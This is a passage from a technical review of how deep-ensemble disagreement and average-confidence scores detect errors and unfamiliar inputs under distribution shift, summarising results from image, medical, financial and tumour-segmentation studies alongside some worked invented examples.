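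A looser setting performed worse. When Sadib and colleagues applied the version designed to let 80% of images through the first step, it answered 227 images and got 83 of them wrong. That error rate, 36.6%, is higher than the rate for all the images. The published counts suggest why:

| Ensemble's answer on TN3K | All images | Answered automatically at the 80% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 162 of 356 wrong (46%) | 83 of 221 wrong (38%) |
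| Benign | 42 of 258 wrong (16%) | 0 of 6 wrong |

The scheme did select the safer "malignant" answers. But it sent nearly all the "benign" answers, which were much more reliable on the new images, to a radiologist. The scheme combines mutual information with two limits on the average probability, so we can't tell which of them caused this. The group could easily compare the three scores by computing AURC for each on TN3K, since it already has the ensemble's predictions and the correct labels and would not need to do any further training.

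Other work on medical signals uses a mean score under shift without testing it against disagreement. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) ranks predictions by the entropy of the average in its selective prediction curves for five unfamiliar groups of sleep recordings, so the curves don't show whether ranking by variance would be better.

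Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022) give a reason to be wary of the mean in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*. They tested five methods, including an ensemble, on heart signals and on recordings of coughs, breathing and voices, with noise and other distortions added. When the task was to detect COVID-19 from sound, one kind of distortion lowered most methods' average entropy at every severity, so the models became more confident even as their predictions got worse.

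This doesn't show that entropy ranked the errors badly, because the wrong answers could still have had the highest entropy. An AUROC computed separately at each severity would show whether they did. Xia and colleagues also mention a diabetic retinopathy benchmark with separate shifts in country and disease severity, which would be good for comparing the mean and the variance.

### Agreement among repeated outputs

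Zheng and colleagues studied software that finds the names of people, organizations and places in financial text. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on about 1,000 sentences from company filings. They then tested it on other filings, on financial news and on general social media posts. The model writes out a list of the names it finds, and the group compared several ways of detecting wrong entries:

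- **Whole-output probability** is the typical probability the model gave to each piece of text in its complete answer.
- **Entity probability** is the same calculation for only the text of the name itself.
- **Agreement** is the share of five randomly sampled answers that contain the name with the same label.

The table gives the AUROC for wrong entries, with the standard deviation over three training runs:

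| | Filings | News | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-output probability | 0.839 ± 0.014 | 0.661 ± 0.015 | 0.626 ± 0.019 |
| Entity probability | 0.801 ± 0.004 | 0.690 ± 0.030 | 0.721 ± 0.011 |
| Agreement | 0.690 ± 0.019 | 0.671 ± 0.048 | 0.682 ± 0.017 |

Agreement overtook whole-output probability because whole-output probability got much worse after the shift, while agreement hardly changed. On news, the two differ by 0.010, which is well within the noise. On social media, they differ by 0.056, and the 95% intervals barely overlap. The best score after the shift was entity probability, which uses only the model's confidence and needs no extra samples.

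Zheng and colleagues suggest that the answer format explains why whole-output probability became less useful. The model must write its list with fixed brackets and field names, which it predicts with near certainty regardless of the text's subject. On social media, the average whole-output probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers. If they are right, the output still contained a useful confidence signal, but the formatting diluted it. An ordinary classifier has no such formatting, so we can infer little from this failure about scores based on an ensemble's average.

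Repeated outputs also measure something different from an ensemble's disagreement. They all come from one set of weights and differ only because the software picks each piece of text at random according to the model's probabilities. If a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of p, and we sample its answer many times and code it as 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p). In the earlier decomposition, this is a member's own uncertainty.

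Disagreement between ensemble members and disagreement between answers sampled from one model can give opposite results. Five members that all predict 0.5 don't disagree, but five answers sampled from any one of them will be split about 94% of the time. Sampling can't show what the model would have learned from a different random start. It helps with written answers because the same name can appear in many different outputs, and sampling roughly adds up their probabilities.

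The result was less clear for a larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion. Agreement had the highest AUROC on both news (0.744) and social media (0.663), but whole-output probability was close behind at 0.720 and 0.637. Zheng and colleagues trained this version only once, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

Their experiment could still be used to test disagreement directly. The group trained the smaller model three times with different random seeds, but used the copies only to measure how much the results varied. One could combine the three copies into an ensemble and compare the mean and variance of their probabilities for each name, on the same news and social media posts.

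## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs beyond what average confidence shows?

Ensemble members are trained on the same data, so they tend to agree on inputs near it, but training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere. Many researchers therefore expect disagreement to rise on unfamiliar inputs, and it usually does. But each member's own confidence also tends to fall on such inputs, and the entropy of the average prediction already reflects that. It is harder to tell whether disagreement still helps identify unfamiliar inputs once we account for the members' individual confidence.

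There is a good argument that disagreement should reveal unfamiliar inputs better than average confidence does. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the entropy of the average prediction is high both when an input is ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge, so it can be a misleading novelty score. A familiar photograph that shows both a cat and a dog might get a higher entropy than an object from an unknown class. Disagreement should stay low on that photograph if every member has learned to split its probability between the two classes in the same way.

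Disagreement can miss unfamiliar inputs because it involves no comparison with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that approximate engineering simulations, makes this point about ensembles. The members' predictions spread out on unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently to them, which has to be checked by experiment.

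### Holding the members' own uncertainty fixed

In the most careful test, Abe and colleagues examined whether an ensemble's variance carries information about a shift that the average member uncertainty does not. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the sum of these two quantities. If the variance does carry separate information, it should be higher on shifted inputs than on familiar ones even when the members are equally unsure about both.

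They tested ensembles using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, ranging from the old AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-101. Each ensemble's members shared a design and differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Some of the shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the original datasets' procedures. Others came from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet. The rest were artificially corrupted.

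The test had five steps:

1. For every image, compute the variance, summed over classes, and the average member uncertainty, which is the mean of 1 − Σp² over the members.
2. Compare the variance on familiar and shifted images without any adjustment.
3. For each dataset, fit a smooth curve that gives the expected variance at each level of average member uncertainty.
4. Add up the gap between the two curves and express it as a percentage of the area under the familiar curve.
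5. Shuffle the images between the two datasets 100 times and repeat the calculation, to see how often chance produces a gap as large.

Step 2 confirmed that variance tends to be higher on shifted images, but the curves in step 3 were almost the same. The gap was about 1% in the main examples, CIFAR-10 versus CINIC-10 and ImageNet versus ImageNetV2. Most other gaps were also small, and many were not statistically significant. Mutual information showed the same pattern.

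Some invented numbers show how both findings can be true. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, and each kind has the same variance in both datasets:

| | Members individually confident | Members individually unsure | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.40 | |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.06 | |
| Share of familiar images | 90% | 10% | 0.015 |
| Share of shifted images | 60% | 40% | 0.030 |

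The average variance doubles only because the shifted data contain more images that are hard for the members. Ranking by either variance or average member uncertainty would detect the shift with an AUROC of 0.65.

If the variance had exactly the same distribution in familiar and shifted data at each level of average member uncertainty, it would add nothing to novelty detection. The best score under the Neyman–Pearson lemma is how common an input is in shifted data relative to familiar data, and this ratio would then depend only on average member uncertainty.

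This also has a consequence for the mean score. If two inputs have the same total uncertainty, the one with more disagreement must have lower average member uncertainty. If shifted inputs become relatively more common as member uncertainty rises, that input is more likely to be the familiar one.

### How far the finding extends

A few corrupted datasets did show a sizable gap, such as the one with the strongest random noise when tested on an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks. Abe and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these cases across networks or corruptions, and they gave more weight to the natural shifts. That seems reasonable, but it means the finding is better supported for new photographs than for corrupted ones.

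A small gap between the curves could also hide a few inputs with unusually high variance. If 1% of the shifted images at every level had twice the normal variance, the curve would rise by only 1%. The unseen machine faults might be such a group, with one or two ensemble members disagreeing strongly while the rest confidently give the wrong answer. The shifted images also all belonged to known classes, so the experiment doesn't test the detection of new classes.

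The original intuition holds for some models. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty follows from an exact formula, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Its uncertainty about the underlying curve was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, even when comparing places with the same noise. The predictions of a deep ensemble's members evidently don't spread out in the same way.

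In a further experiment, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one much wider network. The two had nearly the same accuracy, about 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The ensemble's variance equals the expected improvement from averaging, so these correlations suggest that disagreement largely marks images that a bigger network would also handle better. Such images are more common under shift, but they also occur in familiar data.

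Li, Lu and colleagues have a more general objection to using disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that disagreement reflects uncertainty about which solution fits limited training data, so it shrinks as the data grow. More data of the same kind doesn't stop unfamiliar inputs from appearing, so low disagreement can't show that an input is familiar.

### Photographs of new classes

Xia and Bouganis tested the detection of new classes directly. They trained five ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They then tried to separate ImageNet-200 test images from nine other sets that share none of its classes. These included similar ImageNet classes, plants and animals from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, medical images and random noise.

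One of their scores, energy, uses a network's raw outputs before the softmax:

energy = −log(sum of exp(raw output) over the classes)

Energy is high when all the raw outputs are low, which can mean the input gives the network little evidence for any class. The softmax removes this information because it depends only on the differences between outputs. In a two-class network, for example, raw outputs of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.993, and so do outputs of 4 and −1. But the energies are about −10 and −4, so the second input counts as more unusual. Averaged energy is the mean of the five members' energies. It is neither a mean score nor a disagreement score, because it doesn't use the average prediction and can be high when all members agree.

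The table gives averages over the nine sets:

| Score | AUROC for novelty | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One minus largest average probability | 0.867 | 63.5% |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Entropy of the average | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 47.7% |
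| Averaged energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information computed from five networks detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its false positive rate was 90%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy. Adding mutual information to the members' average entropy, which gives the entropy of their average prediction, hardly changed the results.

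Xia and Bouganis also repeated the conditioning test with mutual information and average entropy. At a given level of average entropy, mutual information was about the same on familiar images and on most of the new classes they plotted. It was slightly higher on textures, where including it did improve detection. So Abe and colleagues' result seems to hold for many new classes, but not all.

Using five networks still helped. Xia and Bouganis treat each network as a separate novelty detector. One may miss an unfamiliar image that the others catch, so averaging their scores cancels some of the mistakes. This explains why average entropy, which contains no disagreement term, was better than a single network's entropy, and why averaging energy also helped.

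Energy isn't always the best choice, however. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes, averaged energy had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.797 for the entropy of the average and 0.779 for mutual information.

### Why confident disagreement is rare

Mutual information is highest when members are each sure of a different answer. If they are individually unsure, there is less room for that. Consider two invented inputs to a five-member ensemble:

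| | Unfamiliar bird | Familiar but difficult photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | All split evenly between the same four bird classes | Four certain of one class, one certain of another |
| Average entropy of the members | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Entropy of the average | 2 bits | 0.72 bits |

Mutual information ranks the familiar photograph as more novel than the bird, while both entropy scores do the reverse. Xia and Bouganis find that many unfamiliar photographs, like the bird, have high average entropy and low mutual information. Mutual information therefore fails on unfamiliar inputs that the members' average entropy identifies.

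With two classes, arithmetic alone guarantees this result, because members that all predict probabilities near 0.5 can't disagree much. With 200 classes, the limit on disagreement is much looser. Each of the five members could spread its probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes, which would give an average entropy of 5.3 bits and a mutual information of 2.3 bits, the highest possible for five members. So arithmetic can't fully explain the result. The members probably also give high probability to the same classes, because they learned similar features from the same images.

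The exception was ImageNet-O, on which mutual information did best. ImageNet-O contains images of unknown classes, selected because a trained network had labeled them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their ensemble members were also individually confident on these images, so they could contradict each other. The selection also removed the images that one network's confidence would have flagged, which probably helped mutual information by putting confidence scores at a disadvantage. Good results on ImageNet-O therefore show that disagreement can catch confident mistakes, but they give little indication of how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

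The method used to create the ensemble members also affects which uncertainty measures rise on unfamiliar inputs. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes classifiers that were trained on images of rectangles and then tested on irregular polygons. In a deep ensemble, both disagreement and average member uncertainty rose. With a Laplace approximation, which samples variations of one trained network's weights, almost all of the increase was in disagreement.

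Training can also increase useful disagreement. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses satellite images to study single networks with several output layers that act as ensemble members. Ordinary training can leave these outputs highly correlated. Training them to agree on familiar images and disagree elsewhere raised the novelty AUROC of mutual information by 0.02 to 0.03 in one of the networks tested. The comparison is with mutual information without the special training, so it doesn't show that disagreement is better than a mean score.

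### Where disagreement did better

Disagreement's clearest success comes from hospital records. *Not Just How Much, But Where* trained a five-member ensemble on 44 measurements of intensive-care patients and tested whether its scores could pick out newborns. The AUROC was 0.752 for mutual information, 0.750 for the variance, and 0.701 for the largest probability. The experiment used one trained ensemble, so we don't know how much the gap would vary between training runs. Still, the gap is fairly large, and the experiment compares both kinds of score on the same inputs.

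*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) reports a similar advantage on data whose classes have a natural order. In ensembles of simple neural networks, disagreement detected novel inputs clearly better than total uncertainty did on every dataset, but it was not always the best score with boosted decision trees.

The paper's suggested reason is that neural networks extrapolate, so each member can be very confident far from the training data. A decision tree instead assigns an unfamiliar input to an existing group of training examples, and if that group contains several classes, the tree's confidence is low. If this is right, the simple networks, like the ensemble members on ImageNet-O, were each confident on unfamiliar inputs, so most of the information about whether an input was unfamiliar came from their disagreement.

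Hofman and colleagues also recommend mutual information for novelty detection, but their experiment answers a narrower question. They trained ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared three disagreement scores, averaging the AUROC over three runs:

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Variance, summed over classes | Dissent weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
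| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information did better than the variance by only 0.004 to 0.010. The dissent score did much worse, although it had been the best of the three for finding errors. It doesn't count differences between members that choose the same class, and those differences can apparently help to reveal an unfamiliar image.

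The comparison doesn't include a mean score, so it can't show whether disagreement is better than the entropy of the average. Hofman and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the kind of shift.

The choice of disagreement score mattered much more in their additional tests on ImageNet, which used variations of one pretrained network instead of an ensemble. With dropout, mutual information detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969, while the variance reached only 0.580. A possible reason is that predictions over 1,000 classes can consist of many tiny probabilities, whose relative differences affect mutual information much more than the variance. The CIFAR-10 results don't show that the two scores are always interchangeable.

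### Singular value ensembles

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* introduces an ensemble that needs fewer resources and compares how well mean and disagreement scores detect unfamiliar inputs and errors. Each layer of a pretrained network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a set of directions and a strength, or singular value, for each. The method keeps the directions fixed and trains separate strengths for each ensemble member, so the members share most of what the network has learned. In most settings, this adds about 1% or less to the number of weights.

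The additional tests used four members trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data:

| Ensemble | Score | AUROC for novelty | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | Entropy of the average | 0.819 | 56.7% |
| Ordinary deep ensemble | Mutual information | 0.825 | 57.0% |
| Singular value ensemble | Entropy of the average | 0.839 | 56.5% |
| Singular value ensemble | Mutual information | 0.827 | 58.6% |

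The paper concludes that mutual information is the more informative score for novelty. Its figures support this only for the ordinary ensemble, where mutual information had a slightly higher AUROC but also a slightly higher false positive rate. For the new method, entropy was better on both measures. All four rows come from a single run, so the 0.006 AUROC advantage in the ordinary ensemble could easily be chance.

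The result for errors is more consistent. The largest probability had a lower AURC than mutual information in both ensembles and left fewer errors at each of the three coverages tested. When the ordinary ensemble kept 70% of its predictions on familiar images, 97.1% of those kept were correct if chosen by the largest probability and 95.4% if chosen by mutual information. For the singular value ensemble, the figures were 96.9% and 95.1%.

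### A larger rise is not necessarily better detection

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, studied software that outlines brain tumors in MRI scans by classifying every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). They trained three networks with different random seeds, then degraded 271 scans from outside the training set by adding noise, blurring them, making their brightness uneven or altering their contrast.

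The variance between the networks rose by about 23% on scans with the most uneven brightness and 31% on those with the strongest blur. A single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5% under the most uneven brightness, even though its calibration error grew by about 25%. The ensemble's confidence changed more than the single network's but much less than the variance did.

These percentages don't show which score best separates degraded scans from clean ones, partly because they depend on the score's scale. Standard deviation ranks voxels in the same order as variance, but if every variance rose by 23% or 31%, the standard deviations would rise by only 11% or 14%. Detection also depends on how much the score normally varies between scans, and Shet and colleagues don't report a novelty AUROC.

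Other experiments also show that the score that rises more can be the worse detector. In the singular value ensemble, mutual information was on average 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, and entropy was 3.0 times as high, but entropy had the higher AUROC. Among the hospital patients, variance rose by a factor of 2.72 and mutual information by a factor of 2.32, but variance was no better at detecting newborns.

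In the tumor study, the AUROC for finding misclassified voxels fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86, as the variance rose. A stronger response to corruption therefore doesn't necessarily help locate errors. If blur raises the variance of every voxel in a scan by the same proportion, the scan's average variance can indicate a problem, but the ranking of its voxels stays the same.

Using the reported signal as an alarm also poses a practical problem, because Shet and colleagues measured it only in and around the tumor, a region they defined partly from the reference outline. A hospital would have no such outline for a new scan, so it would need to test the signal with a region based only on the software's prediction.

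### Which results conflict

Several studies appear to conflict because they make different comparisons. Hofman and colleagues found mutual information to be the best of three disagreement scores, while Xia and Bouganis found it worse than entropy. These findings are compatible because the first comparison didn't include a mean score such as entropy. The tumor study doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues either. It reports an overall rise in variance, which Abe and colleagues also found, and doesn't hold the members' own uncertainty fixed. It also relies on artificial corruption, where Abe and colleagues' results were least consistent.

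Another conflict between studies probably comes from a difference in baselines. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports that discarding corrupted ImageNet pictures by ensemble disagreement continued to work as the corruption grew, while a confidence score gave increasingly poor estimates of accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues found that mean scores detected errors better at every severity. But the first experiment used a single network as the classifier and the ensemble only to measure disagreement. A fair test of disagreement would also include the confidence of the ensemble's average prediction, which can be computed from the predictions the ensemble has already made.

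The advantage of the largest probability for errors and the occasional advantage of mutual information for novelty don't conflict, because the targets are different.

The conflict between ImageNet-200 and the hospital records is harder to dismiss because both experiments used ordinary five-member ensembles, tested novelty detection, and compared disagreement with a confidence-based score. On ImageNet-200, the entropy of the average prediction beat mutual information, the disagreement score, by an average of 0.047. On the hospital records, mutual information beat the largest probability by an average of 0.051. Using entropy on the hospital records too might narrow mutual information's lead, but the results for ordered classes also favor disagreement over total uncertainty.

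The best explanation so far is that disagreement helps when the members are individually confident about unfamiliar inputs, as they seem to have been on ImageNet-O. They may have been similarly confident about newborns in the patient data, though this is an inference. Comparing the members' average entropy on newborns and intensive-care patients would help test it. If average entropy is clearly higher on newborns, and mutual information still helps distinguish them from intensive-care patients with the same average entropy, the explanation is incomplete.

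## What happens when the members share the same mistake?

Ensemble members can all confidently give the same wrong answer on an unfamiliar input. If their predicted probabilities also match, no disagreement score can flag the input. The more errors the members share, the less useful these scores are, and counting shared errors requires labels.

### Errors that two members share

Take two members and two classes. For each input, let a be 1 if the first member is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define b in the same way for the second member. If exactly one member is wrong, they must have given different answers. If both are wrong, they must have given the same answer, since there is only one wrong answer to give. For every input, therefore,

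a + b = (1 if the members disagree, 0 if they agree) + 2ab

Averaging over all inputs and dividing by two gives

average error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + rate at which both are wrong

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, apply this identity to larger ensembles by averaging over randomly drawn pairs of members. Some invented counts for 1,000 familiar and 1,000 shifted inputs show what it implies:

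| | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Both members right | 850 | 650 |
| Only the first wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Only the second wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 250 |
| Disagreement rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average error rate | 10% | 30% |

After the shift, the error rate triples while the disagreement rate stays the same. A reviewer who checks every disagreement finds 50 of the first member's 100 errors on the familiar data, but only 50 of its 300 errors on the shifted data.

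Germain and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error rate in a new domain without labels. They can measure disagreement directly in the new domain, but they have to estimate the shared errors from labeled data in the old domain, scaled up according to how much the two domains differ. The bound also needs a term for the part of the new domain that has no counterpart in the old one, and it is useful only if that part is small. We would doubt that it is small when the new domain contains an unseen type of fault.

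With more than two classes, two members can both be wrong and still disagree, for example if one calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a horse. Comparing their votes then misses an error only when both members give the same wrong answer.

The same limit applies to forecasts of continuous quantities. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used simulations of a changing climate to test ensembles that forecast El Niño. The spread between members rose consistently under the shift. It predicted how much the ensemble improved on its members, but it didn't predict the size of the members' errors.

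### When the mean score fails as well

The identity counts answers and ignores confidence. A score based on probabilities can therefore still catch some shared errors. In these three invented cases, all five members give the same wrong answer:

| | Equally unsure | Unequally sure | Equally sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for the wrong answer | All 0.55 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | All 0.98 |
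| Share of dissenting votes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One minus largest average probability | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The mean score flags the first case, but the variance misses it. Such cases may be common under shift, given that variance adds little once we know the members' average uncertainty. Both scores give some warning in the second case.

In the third case both scores fail, and so would any other score computed only from the members' probabilities. It would give this input the same value as one the ensemble gets right with the same five probabilities. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as the size of the raw outputs or the distance to the training data.

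### How often members are wrong together

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) compared how often pairs of members were wrong together when the networks came from the same "basin" and when they came from different ones. Two networks share a basin if blending their weights in any proportion gives another network that performs about as well. The group made same-basin networks by training two copies with the same starting weights on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, then adding blends of the two. Members of the comparison ensembles each started from different random weights.

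| | ResNet, same basin | ResNet, different starts | VGG, same basin | VGG, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, same answer | 19.7% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 11.2% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4.5% | 8.1% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy of averaged predictions | 72.2% | 78.2% | 72.9% | 78.0% |

Different starts nearly halved the rate of identical mistakes. The rate at which both members were wrong fell less, from 24.2% to 18.6% for the ResNets. Part of the benefit therefore came from cases where both members were still wrong but now gave different answers, which made the error visible as disagreement. In simpler networks without convolutional layers, identical mistakes fell less, from 24.5% to 18.5%.

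The blended networks are similar by construction, which exaggerates the contrast with a standard ensemble. The shift in this experiment is also between the two halves of the training data, and the group tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so these rates don't show how often members share mistakes on images from a new source.

The result may still help explain why the variance did poorly in the earlier benchmark of corrupted photographs. The networks in that benchmark were fine-tuned from shared pretrained weights, and Hepburn and colleagues cite evidence that such networks tend to end up in the same loss basin.

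Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about real test-time shift in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both the original photographs and versions with the most severe level of artificial corruption. On the originals, a deep ensemble reduced a single network's error rate from 5.9% to 4.8%, removing about a fifth of the errors. On the corrupted photographs, the rate fell only from 44.2% to 42.5%, or about one error in 26. Averaging can't correct a mistake that most members share, so this small gain suggests that they shared many. Members can also be wrong in different ways, so confirming this would require counting how often pairs of members make the same mistake.

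Members can become more alike as training continues. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, studied last-layer ensembles, in which one network has many output layers that act as members. They used 100 members and tracked the variance of their predictions, averaged over images and classes. In some experiments, this variance fell to nearly zero after long training, so the 100 members behaved like one. These members share all the earlier layers, so separately trained networks may not become alike in the same way.

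### BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that behaves like one network

BatchEnsemble saves memory by sharing one table of weights per layer among all its members. Each member also has two short lists of numbers, one to rescale the table's rows and one to rescale its columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

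The saving restricts how different the members can be. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weight combinations available to BatchEnsemble are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. This doesn't show that the members will behave alike, so the group also tested them. The table gives results on the severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another disagreement score, in the last column.

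| | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy and calibration were close to a single network's, and its members disagreed roughly one twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical answers, even on shifted and unfamiliar images.

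The score may still rank errors well when disagreement is low, since only the order of the inputs matters. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test how well it detects errors. They used smaller networks and shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble work, which reported better results, and they attribute much of the difference to scale. Measuring disagreement on some shifted data would be a sensible check before relying on the variance of a low-compute ensemble.

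### Self-training ensembles

Instead of hoping that members will differ on difficult inputs, developers can train them to do so. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train an ensemble of "check models" to find the errors of a classifier already in use. The method needs the labeled training data and a batch of unlabeled inputs from the new domain:

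1. Start with an empty list of suspected errors.
2. Train several check models on the labeled data. From the second round onwards, also train them on the suspected errors, with a small weight.
3. Let the check models vote on every unlabeled input.
4. Make a new list of the inputs where the majority vote differs from the classifier's answer, and give each one the majority's answer as a provisional label.
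5. Return to step 2, for five rounds in the experiments.

The final list contains the suspected errors, and the share of inputs not on it is the estimated accuracy.

The provisional labels only have to keep the check models from returning to the classifier's answer, so they don't need to be correct. Correct labels can also help the check models recognize similar inputs. Chen and colleagues observed that the new models agreed more on the listed inputs but remained diverse on the others, and this diversity could reveal further errors.

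They tested two ways of building the ensemble. The first trains each member from different random starting weights. The second, representation matching, trains a single network so that its internal features have a similar distribution on old and new inputs, and uses copies saved after each pass through the data as members.

The table shows the average F1 score for detecting errors. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that are errors with the share of errors that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The confidence column uses only the original classifier's largest probability. Proxy Risk is an earlier method that trains one check model to disagree with the classifier as much as possible on the new inputs, while also matching features.

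| Data | Confidence | Proxy Risk | Random starts | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from different sources | 0.467 | 0.844 | 0.698 | 0.881 |
| Office objects from different cameras and a shop | 0.281 | 0.605 | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.850 | 0.654 | 0.872 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Reviews of other products | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.426 |

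Representation matching came first on all five, but its lead on the product reviews was tiny, and random starts did worse than confidence there. On the digits, adding members and adding rounds each improved the results.

The confidence baseline may look worse than it is, because F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking. If a classifier is wrong on 44% of images, as Zamyatin and colleagues' single network was on similar data, flagging every image gives an F1 of 0.61. Confidence scored only 0.505 on corrupted CIFAR-10, which suggests the cut-off was badly placed. The table also doesn't compare the mean and variance of the check models' predictions, so it can't show which would find more errors.

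Chen and colleagues prove that the method works if the check models are usually right where the classifier is right, keep disagreeing with it on the listed inputs, and are either right or diverse on the remaining errors. The third condition fails when the check models share the classifier's mistake.

In one test, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits was given digits on photographic backgrounds. On the errors that were hardest to detect, two check models disagreed only about 27% of the time in the least diverse round. With the measured values, the theorem's guarantee still allows the method to wrongly flag up to 32% of the classifier's correct answers. The method did far better in practice, and across all the digit tests, representation matching estimated the accuracy to within 2.3 percentage points on average.

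Knowing something about the shift in advance helps in choosing between the two versions. Matching features can go wrong when the classes occur in different proportions in the new data, as they did in the wildlife photographs. Random starts avoid that problem but don't make the check models more accurate on the new inputs, so this version relies entirely on the models' diversity.

### Training classifiers to disagree on new data

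A related approach tests whether another answer would fit the known data just as well. Ginsberg (2023), in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, trains classifiers to agree with an existing one on known data and disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. This should be hard if the known data determine the answers to the new inputs. If it is easy, the existing classifier's answers to those inputs depended largely on chance.

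Ginsberg mainly uses this in a test called Detectron, which checks whether a batch of data has shifted in a harmful way. The test trains ensembles to disagree on familiar inputs that were not used in training, and repeats this 100 times to find a normal level of disagreement. It raises an alarm if an ensemble trained to disagree on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs. With only 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the test detected the shift in 83% of trials.

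The same ensembles can also help with selective prediction. As Ginsberg added members, accuracy rose on the inputs where all of them agreed, for both familiar and shifted photographs. But training for too long made the classifiers disagree about everything, including familiar images, so developers have to stop early. The type of classifier also matters, because a very flexible one can disagree even close to the training data, while an overly simple one may be unable to represent the alternative that would have exposed an error.

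D-BAT trains ensemble members to disagree on unfamiliar data so that they don't all rely on the same misleading shortcut. Other work finds the greatest possible disagreement and uses it to put an upper limit on a classifier's error rate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses of disagreement.

These methods are designed to maximize the disagreement rate on new data minus the disagreement rate on known data. Ordinary training can't do this directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers and so doesn't show which direction is better. Developers minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, minimizing either of two common losses may not maximize disagreement, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible classifier.

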